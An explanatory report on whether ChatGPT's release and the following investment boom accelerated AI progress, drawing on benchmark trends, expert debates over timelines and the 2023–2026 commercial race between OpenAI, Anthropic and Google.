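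New developers also appeared after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's list of 149 tested models from December 2021 to December 2025 includes no Chinese model from before ChatGPT. For 2023, it includes models from four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and DeepSeek) and from American newcomers such as MosaicML and Databricks. The list omits models with too few test results, so it understates how many developers were already active in 2022. Still, DeepSeek, its Chinese rival Moonshot and Elon Musk's company xAI were all founded in 2023.

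The newcomers did little to advance the frontier directly. Epoch AI counts 23 record-setting models between March 2023 and June 2026, with separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All 23 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which all had chatbots before ChatGPT's release. Competition from newcomers may have made these three companies hurry, but they would have been at the front without the boom.

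### Computing power for training

Epoch AI estimates that developers have increased the computing power used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020. That estimate fits one rate to the whole period, so it alone cannot show whether the pace changed in 2022. But growth was already fast. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that computing power grew 4.2 times a year after 2018, with a 90% confidence range of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds.

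Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, which is growth of 4.5 times a year between their release dates. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or growth of 3.9 times a year from GPT-4. These estimates are too rough for the difference between the two rates to mean much, but they show no sign that growth sped up. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took only about three times as much computing as GPT-4.

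But the boom may have kept this trend going. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, or more than 40-fold in three years, according to Epoch AI. Few investors would have kept paying for such increases if chatbots had remained a research curiosity, so without ChatGPT or something like it, growth in training compute might have slowed by 2024 or 2025.

### Test scores

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimated these rates by fitting a line with one bend to the 17 models that set a record on release between December 2021 and December 2025. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024.

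Epoch AI puts the 90% range for this speed-up at 1.3 to 3.1 times, and for the date of the bend at March 2023 to August 2024. All of those dates fall after ChatGPT's release, which is at least consistent with a delayed effect. A bent line fitted better than a straight one in 90% of random resamplings of the data by one standard measure, and in about 80% by another. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, but its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single bend.

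The slower rate of 8 points a year also averages over a lot of variation. In the 14 months up to GPT-4's release in March 2023, the top score rose from 110 to 126, or about 14 points a year. The boom could not have caused that rise, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. In the next 14 months, the first full year of the boom, the top score rose by less than 3 points. It then rose by nearly 26 points in 18 months. On this reading, progress nearly paused in 2023 and then returned to roughly its earlier pace.

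The early scores are limited evidence because only four of the 17 record-setters came out before ChatGPT, and the range for GPT-4 alone runs from 115 to 133. More than half of the rise up to GPT-4 also came from one model, GPT-3.5. But these weaknesses can't easily explain all of the pause in 2023, because GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* called GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch".

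The boom may even have contributed to the pause. OpenAI was diverting training computers to ChatGPT, Google was busy turning LaMDA into Bard, and engineers who were keeping a popular product running were not building the next model.

A second series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, the time horizon is about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It doubled about every six and a half months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, every eight months or more from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every four months or slightly more, on average, from then to Opus 4.5. Here too, progress seems to have been slightly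 slower just after ChatGPT and much faster later.

METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about a later update, reports a doubling about every three and a half months for models released from 2024 on, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's analysis of the series found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

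| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed | Time after ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 times a year since 2020 | The same | No change reported | – | Epoch AI |
| Capabilities index, all record-setters | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | April 2024 | 16 months | Epoch AI |
| Capabilities index, other models against reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 | 21 months | Epoch AI |
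| Time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.5 months | 2024 | 13 months or more | *METR Time Horizons* |

The two capability series are not fully independent evidence. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a measurement flaw affecting both could explain their shared acceleration in 2024. The index also has no natural unit, so 10 points in 2022 may not represent as much progress as 10 points in 2025, just as an IQ gain from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as one from 115 to 130. The ratio of an earlier rate to a later one therefore depends partly on how Epoch AI constructed the scale.

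### Reasoning models and the boom

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of ability to compare how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on three of the measures, and that the best description overall was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models had made a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

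The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it covers only about a year before reasoning models. The three that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. If the boom had improved AI generally, the acceleration should have been more even across the measures.

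Whether the boom sped up AI progress depends largely on whether reasoning models would have arrived when they did without it. There is a straightforward case that they would not have. Reinforcement learning on top of a strong language model uses a lot of computing, both in training and whenever the model answers, and investors were paying for it. The timing also fits, since new money takes a year or two to produce data centres and research results.

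But the method used to build reasoning models seems to have mattered more than the size of the budget. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored well above GPT-4 on the index after using about a fifth as much computing in training, by Epoch AI's estimates. DeepSeek was a product of the boom and could learn from OpenAI's example, so R1 does not show that anyone could have built a reasoning model in 2022.

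The uneven timing across companies also suggests that a new training method, rather than more investment, caused the speed-up. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist argued that the faster pace in 2024 came from OpenAI (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page that dates from 2024). Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Investors had been funding both companies throughout, so more money should have helped both at about the same time. A new training method would spread from one company to the next, as this speed-up seems to have done.

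### The speed-ups of 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used data from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

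Nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic was only now benefiting from large-scale reasoning training. Another LessWrong user, dprkay, replotted the published scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fitted well. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's report as a sign that Anthropic had already passed Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research rather than because the company has more computing power.

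OpenAI's figures show a different pattern. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any fine-tuning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

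The slow period matters more than the fast one for judging ChatGPT's effect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had barely lower loss than GPT-4, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI benefited most from the boom, yet for about three years the money hardly improved its underlying models on this measure. Loss started falling quickly more than three years after ChatGPT's release. gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research that had accumulated.

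The size of the 2026 break is uncertain. Pachocki measured loss on a small sample of OpenAI's code, and neither the capabilities index nor METR's index shows a similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain the mismatch.

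In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, used his company's loss curve to argue that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, less than the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. This weakens the idea that the boom sped up progress mainly by paying for larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas. The boom could therefore have led to faster improvements in algorithms by paying for more experiments.

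AI-assisted research may also be a late result of the boom, since it depends on coding tools that companies built partly because customers would pay for them. If so, a later boom would have delayed this speed-up too, and the delay would not have shrunk when progress became faster.

### How much a postponed boom would delay

If a boom raises the rate of progress from g₀ to g₁, starting it d months late delays later milestones by d × (1 − g₀/g₁). The index rose about 15 points a year from April 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18, which is a reasonable value for g₁. It is harder to estimate g₀, the rate at which the index would have risen over the same period without the boom.

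g₀ could be as high as about 14, the pace in the months before GPT-4's release, in which case the boom added almost nothing. If the boom caused the whole change in 2024, g₀ is about 8. It could be even lower if investors would have stopped paying for larger models without the boom, and the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the earlier rate is 6. A value of 12 would mean that the boom caused a little under half of the rise from 8 to 15, and that the rest came from reasoning models and other discoveries that would have happened anyway.

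The table applies these values to three postponements: the three months by which Anthropic may have delayed the first capable chatbot, the seven months that delay might have been if OpenAI had not heard about Claude, and Google's 14 months.

| Rate without the boom (g₀), against 15 with it | Boom starts 3 months late | 7 months late | 14 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
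| 12 points a year | 18 days | 6 weeks | Nearly 3 months |
| 8 points a year | 6 weeks | A little over 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 6 points a year | Nearly 2 months | 4 months | 8 to 9 months |

The longest delay in each column is nine times the shortest, and the delay could also be zero. Time horizons do not narrow the range much. If the boom caused all of the acceleration in time horizons, the delay would be 29% of the postponement if the pace rose by 40%, and 50% if it doubled.

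The top two rows seem more likely, because progress sped up more than a year after ChatGPT, at different times at different companies, and mostly on the kinds of task that reasoning training improves. If so, Anthropic's three months of holding back would have delayed later AI systems by one to three weeks, and Google's 14 months by one to three months. Systems that arrived before the spring of 2024 would hardly have been delayed, because the boom had not yet sped up progress.

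Even these figures may be too high if the boom mainly made the first reasoning models arrive sooner. On Epoch AI's trend lines, those models started nearly 5 points above the others, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. Delaying a one-off jump delays only the milestones it would have passed, because the index returns to where it would have been once the jump happens.

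## Expert estimates of how much ChatGPT sped things up

In early 2023 two people who follow AI closely argued about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. One guessed one to four weeks and the other eight to 16 weeks. Both showed enough of their arithmetic to make clear where they disagreed.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to fine-tune ChatGPT. In late January 2023 he defended that work in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics thought the research had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One of them, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with Christiano in the comments.

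Habryka opened by claiming that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much money he thought would go into AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. For his original claim to hold, ChatGPT, by far the biggest AI product in years, had to account for only 8% to 20% of that amount.

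Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was more or less willing to accept the $10 billion figure, since it was only 2% to 5% of the total. He guessed that an increase of that size would take one to two weeks off the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If the increase lasted only a year, the effect would be less than a week. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

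Habryka started from the same $10 billion but thought it would speed up AGI more than an average $10 billion of AI spending. Much AI investment pays for applications, whereas a good part of this money would go straight towards AGI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. Applied to Christiano's one to two weeks, that gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher, at eight to 16 weeks, partly because he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He didn't put a number on that chance, but a 10% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year, for example, would add about five weeks to the average. He acknowledged that his estimate was rough and said he had "huge uncertainty" about the multiplier.

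Christiano had also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit gave out too much of it. If ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion, then so did GPT-3, the Transformer, Google's early caution and many other things, and together they would explain far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out a flaw in his own objection. Independent causes partly cancel out, so the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter gave the simpler example of two founders who would not have started a company without each other, so each can take credit for the whole company.

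### Extra money or early money

The multiplier explains much of the difference between the two estimates, but Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because language models had become much better than people realised. "That gap was going to get closed sooner or later", he wrote, and he thought GPT-4 would probably have closed it if ChatGPT had not. He therefore preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. Habryka expected the investment ChatGPT attracted to add to the total.

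GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the boom would otherwise have started with GPT-4, ChatGPT cannot have brought later AI systems forward by more than 15 weeks, and it could have done that only if progress would have stopped completely without the boom. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would be right if the boom made progress 7% to 37% faster. Habryka's estimate of eight weeks would be right only if the boom more than doubled the pace of progress, and his estimate of 16 weeks only if the boom would otherwise have started later than GPT-4.

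Test scores fit Christiano's estimate better than Habryka's. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 15 points a year with the boom. If it would have risen 12 to 14 points a year without the boom, which seems more likely than a much slower rise, a 15-week postponement would delay later systems by one to three weeks. If it would have risen only six to eight points a year, the delay would be seven to nine weeks, which just reaches the bottom of Habryka's range.

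Christiano was probably right that GPT-4 would have closed the gap, because it was a much better model and OpenAI had planned to release chatbots along with it. But the public had ignored chatbots before, and OpenAI might have missed its planned release date. If the more likely index figures are right, each extra month of waiting would have delayed later systems by only two to six days.

Habryka doubted that other companies could easily have replaced ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was responsible for at least half of its impact, and that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that had set up the method. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and OpenAI had trained it to talk to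 the public, whereas earlier models were meant for software developers.

Both sides had little evidence. One commenter had found ChatGPT about as good as a model OpenAI had offered to developers a few days earlier. Another, who had tested that model's predecessor, noticed on ChatGPT's first day that ChatGPT was much better at conversation. Habryka soon pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently not had RLHF and which he thought behaved too badly to be a viable product. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that even LaMDA did not in early 2022.

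Google's chief executive has since said that LaMDA had not had enough RLHF, which supports Habryka's view of how far behind Google was. But Habryka's reason for leaving out Anthropic, that Claude's developers had learned their trade at OpenAI, matters only for who deserves credit for the method. It would not have made the public wait any longer for Claude.

Both men suspected that the number of people and companies joining the field mattered more than the weeks of speedup. Habryka especially disliked the prospect of Google and Microsoft racing towards AGI. He thought they were much less careful than the existing leaders and that their involvement would make regulation harder. One reader replied that huge companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more, and that a run of startling products might make the public want regulation. Habryka was right that ChatGPT would draw in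 more competitors, but the newcomers have done little to advance the frontier directly.

Christiano also expected a later jump in investment to cancel most of the benefit of going slower. He thought that if developers avoid making AI useful, people underestimate it for longer, and investment then rises more abruptly when they discover what it can do. He also thought that most useful safety research would happen once systems were close to being dangerous, so he valued extra weeks early on less than extra weeks at that stage.

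### Imagining away Anthropic or OpenAI

A larger estimate appeared in mid-2023 in the comments on a post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had suggested that a successful but careful AI company could reduce the risks from AI. One reader objected that such a company makes its rivals hurry, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AGI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. The reader based most of this estimate on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The reader thought OpenAI would otherwise have had no serious competitor and could have relaxed.

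A rumour about Claude seems to have brought ChatGPT's release forward by two to four months. The case that GPT-4 also came out earlier than it otherwise would have is weaker, because OpenAI was reportedly considering a March 2023 launch for it before ChatGPT existed.

Karnofsky replied that it was "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product earlier would bring forward world-transforming AI by the same amount. Research would have continued if OpenAI had waited, and he thought the companies already in the field had enough money to go at nearly full speed in the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later if ChatGPT had come out later, so some of the time gained would have been wasted.

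Karnofsky described two ways a boom could work. Perhaps ChatGPT created so much excitement that money and talent arrived as fast as they could, in which case starting the boom three months earlier would put everything three months ahead. Or perhaps investors respond to how good the best visible AI is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4's stays the same. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

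The reader thought that releasing a product three months early might bring AGI forward by more than three months, because the effect would grow over time as earlier investment brought in more talent and AI itself sped up research. Karnofsky couldn't see how, since the launches that excite investors were nearly certain to happen before AGI anyway, and moving them all forward by three months should move AGI forward by three months at most. His argument seems right unless the early start also changes how strong the boom is. On the more likely index figures, releasing ChatGPT two to four months early would have brought later systems forward by four days to three and a half weeks.

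Another LessWrong commenter made a much larger estimate in 2023, guessing that something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 and invested in RLHF. The commenter called this "eyeballing" and had little confidence in it. The guess looks too long compared with Rethink Priorities' estimate of one to 18 months for another developer to discover what OpenAI found with GPT-3.

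The same commenter pointed out that all of these estimates depend on an assumption about what drives progress toward AGI. If AGI will arrive whenever computing power becomes cheap enough, an early chatbot lets people see what is coming but doesn't bring AGI closer. If progress depends on a series of discoveries, making one early moves up everything that follows. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case. Even so, keeping a chatbot private doesn't undo the discovery behind it, which is one reason the estimates for ChatGPT's release are in weeks and the estimate for OpenAI's research is in years.

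### The forecasts OpenAI asked for

OpenAI also asked outside forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, to predict how releasing GPT-4 would affect the pace of AI development. It asked how changes to the release's timing, the publicity around it and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

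OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, their names, the signs of acceleration they considered, or any probabilities. Readers therefore can't tell whether waiting six months would have slowed the field by days or by months. Skilled forecasters would be expected to predict that waiting would reduce acceleration, so knowing only that they did adds little. OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. It released GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months and did not explain why.

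It would also help to know when the forecasters answered, since delaying GPT-4 could achieve much less once ChatGPT had started the boom.

In a separate study of international effects, OpenAI found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It listed several things that could speed up this competition, including government innovation policies and scientists sharing practical know-how. The prediction about demand seems to have been correct, since several Chinese developers released chatbots or language models in 2023, but ChatGPT had probably created much of that demand before GPT-4 came out.

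### How the estimates have aged

Habryka's $10 billion was a plausible guess for 2023. Private investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion that year while private investment in AI as a whole fell, so investors seem to have moved money into chatbots from other kinds of AI. Such a shift fits Habryka's multiplier better than his claim of extra money, because it puts more money into general-purpose AI without changing the total. Investment in generative AI in 2025 was far larger than the sum the two men were arguing about, but very little of it depends on ChatGPT's release date if GPT-4 would have started a similar boom 15 weeks later.

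One commenter thought at the time that Habryka's estimate of total AI investment was too high. The commenter calculated that if four big companies invested $50 billion each, each could hire about 55,000 people, when their entire workforces numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would instead invest a total of about $50 billion. With Habryka's $100 billion for new companies, the total is $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7%. By Christiano's reckoning, that would bring AGI forward by roughly three weeks, which is still within the range he gave.

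The only explicit revision came in a later comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, apparently by Habryka, which raised an earlier estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. The commenter had not expected ChatGPT to grow as fast as the bank UBS estimated, to 100 million monthly users in January 2023. If the increase applied to the number of weeks, eight to 16 would become 12 to 24, and the upper half of that range is hard to defend if GPT-4 would have started the boom anyway. UBS relied on web traffic data, and the New York Times reported only a little over 30 million users at about the same time.

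Christiano later added a footnote to his post in which he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He did not think that bringing "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was a major downside. He has an obvious reason to prefer a low figure, but he also placed himself among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI.

Karnofsky changed his mind more about the effect of future AI companies than about the effect of ChatGPT. In mid-2022 he worried a good deal that a careful AI company would speed up the field. After ChatGPT he thought one more company would make much less difference, though he remained ambivalent. He later joined Anthropic, so he had a stake in the answer when he argued, in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down.

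Neither Christiano nor Habryka seems to have redone the calculation with investment figures from 2025 and 2026. Nobody can test their estimates against forecasts of when AGI will arrive either, because those forecasts change too much for an effect of a few weeks to be visible. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts doubted in 2025 that AGI was close, but in early 2026 predicted that AI was about to start improving itself explosively.

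## Who gained the lead, and how long it lasted

OpenAI took the lead when it released ChatGPT, and how long it stayed ahead depends on the measure. It still has far more users than Anthropic. It earned more revenue than Anthropic until the spring of 2026. Its lead in model capability lasted about a year after GPT-4 came out, and several companies have had the best model since.

Users bring a company feedback and fame, and revenue and a high valuation help it pay for computing power. A lead in capability matters most to people who worry about advanced AI, because the company with the strongest model meets new dangers first and decides how to handle them.

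### What OpenAI gained in 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT's audience kept growing after its initial surge. Altman said that 100 million people used it weekly in November 2023, and 300 million in December 2024. Anthropic did not open a chat website to the general public until July 2023, and then only in the United States and Britain.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Its revenue for all of 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was therefore earning nearly ten times as much as Anthropic.

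Investors saw a similar gap. They valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $157 billion in October 2024, and Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and $18 billion in early 2024. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, since OpenAI was already worth about $14 billion in 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old.

Google lost more prestige than money. The market value of its parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion on 8 February 2023, after reporters noticed a mistake in an advertisement for Bard, but the shares recovered within months. Alphabet's annual reports show that revenue from search advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. ChatGPT had become the chatbot most people thought of first, but it had not damaged the search business that Google's executives worried about.

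OpenAI also had the best model in 2023, but it had trained GPT-4 before it released its chatbot, so releasing first doesn't explain that lead. If Anthropic or Google had released a chatbot in the summer of 2022, it would have had the best one available for a few months, until GPT-4 overtook it. Apart from user feedback, the two companies lost little technical ground by holding back.

### Google's recovery and Anthropic's growth

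OpenAI entered 2025 as the "undisputed leader", in the words of Quartz, but GPT-5 disappointed many users in August. On prediction markets, OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. In November Google released Gemini 3 to rave reviews and could offer it to everyone who used its search engine. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier, and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising.

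ChatGPT kept most of its audience throughout. When Gemini 3 came out, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Google was reporting 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. A monthly count is a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once or twice. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers, according to an interview with Friar reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

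Anthropic caught up by selling to businesses. In late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to the Reuters report in Daily Sabah. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Reuters treats that update as the turning point in the rivalry, after Anthropic had spent about three years catching up. By June 2026 more than 1,000 businesses were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, an analyst said in DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026).

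Anthropic was also worth more than OpenAI by then, at $965 billion against $852 billion. The comparison slightly favored Anthropic because OpenAI's figure came from an older funding round, which OpenAI announced in February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In early November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

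Two weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. A week later *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies, put it at about $1.2 trillion because it counted only the traded shares.

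The most recent news favours Anthropic. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its asking valuation. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price, and Parekh put the company's annualised revenue at $81 billion.

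The two companies are level in capability. Their best public models both score about 174 on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scored 150. Google is still competing too, and its new Neon model is taking business from both companies on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models.

### Consumers, businesses and the dispute over revenue

Anthropic leads among businesses, and OpenAI leads among consumers. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Friar said that businesses and consumers each bring in about half, which would put its business revenue at about $5 billion. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), most of it from businesses. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but OpenAI is trying to earn money from them through advertising and had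 signed up 100,000 advertisers by October.

Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the money, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product.

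OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in April that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic replied that it is the seller in deals made through cloud companies, which only distribute its product. Two people told Reuters that Dresser was trying to reassure staff who were demoralised by Anthropic's growth.

In September several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, but it turned out to be about $50 billion. Sources told Mills that the higher number came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays another account, in which a single investor estimated the number after Friar said that annualised revenue had grown 70% in three months. In *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, 董 summarises a Bloomberg report that investors who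 tried to convert one company's figures into the other's lacked the information to do it accurately.

A rough conversion is still enough to show who is ahead. The table works backwards from third-quarter revenue using the growth rates each company reported. The last column raises OpenAI's revenue by 40%, the increase from $50 billion to $70 billion.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, its own method | OpenAI, raised by 40% |
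|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $8 billion |
| April to June | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $9.4 billion |
| July to September | $17 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter by either count, so the dispute affects the size of its lead but probably not when it began. That was about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch and three years after Claude's, which fits Reuters' estimate.

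Quarterly revenue is also a more reliable guide than the annualised figures both companies often quote. In October OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the annualised $70 billion it hoped to reach by December. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was quoting an annualised figure of more than $9 billion, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion.

### What the holdbacks cost the companies that waited

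The clearest cost of Google's caution came in August 2024, when the company reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology and brought back LaMDA's creators, Shazeer and De Freitas. Shazeer became one of the leaders of the Gemini project. Google was large enough to afford the deal, which recovered some of what it had lost by holding back.

Character.AI's history also suggests that Google and Anthropic gave up only a chance at the lead. Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public before ChatGPT came out, yet within two years its founders were working for Google again. Releasing Claude earlier might have made Anthropic as famous as OpenAI, but that was far from certain.

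Waiting probably made it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. A company worth $4 billion has to sell a fifth of itself to raise $1 billion, whereas one worth $29 billion has to sell only about a thirtieth. Anthropic needed billions in 2023 and 2024, when its valuation was still low, and the early shareholders cannot get back the share of the company they gave up. They have kept control in other ways. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate trust appoints most of the board, according to a Register article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

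Amodei's description of the decision as "very commercially expensive" is harder to accept from the head of a company that raised $81 billion in a day. But Anthropic's growth owes a lot to things nobody could have counted on in 2022, such as how good language models would become at programming and how many businesses would pay for that, so its recovery doesn't prove that giving up the lead cost little.

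Some of OpenAI's advantages also became handicaps. Friar said that its contract with Microsoft had restricted it while Anthropic was selling through several cloud providers. Its huge free audience is also costly to serve. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, while Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million.

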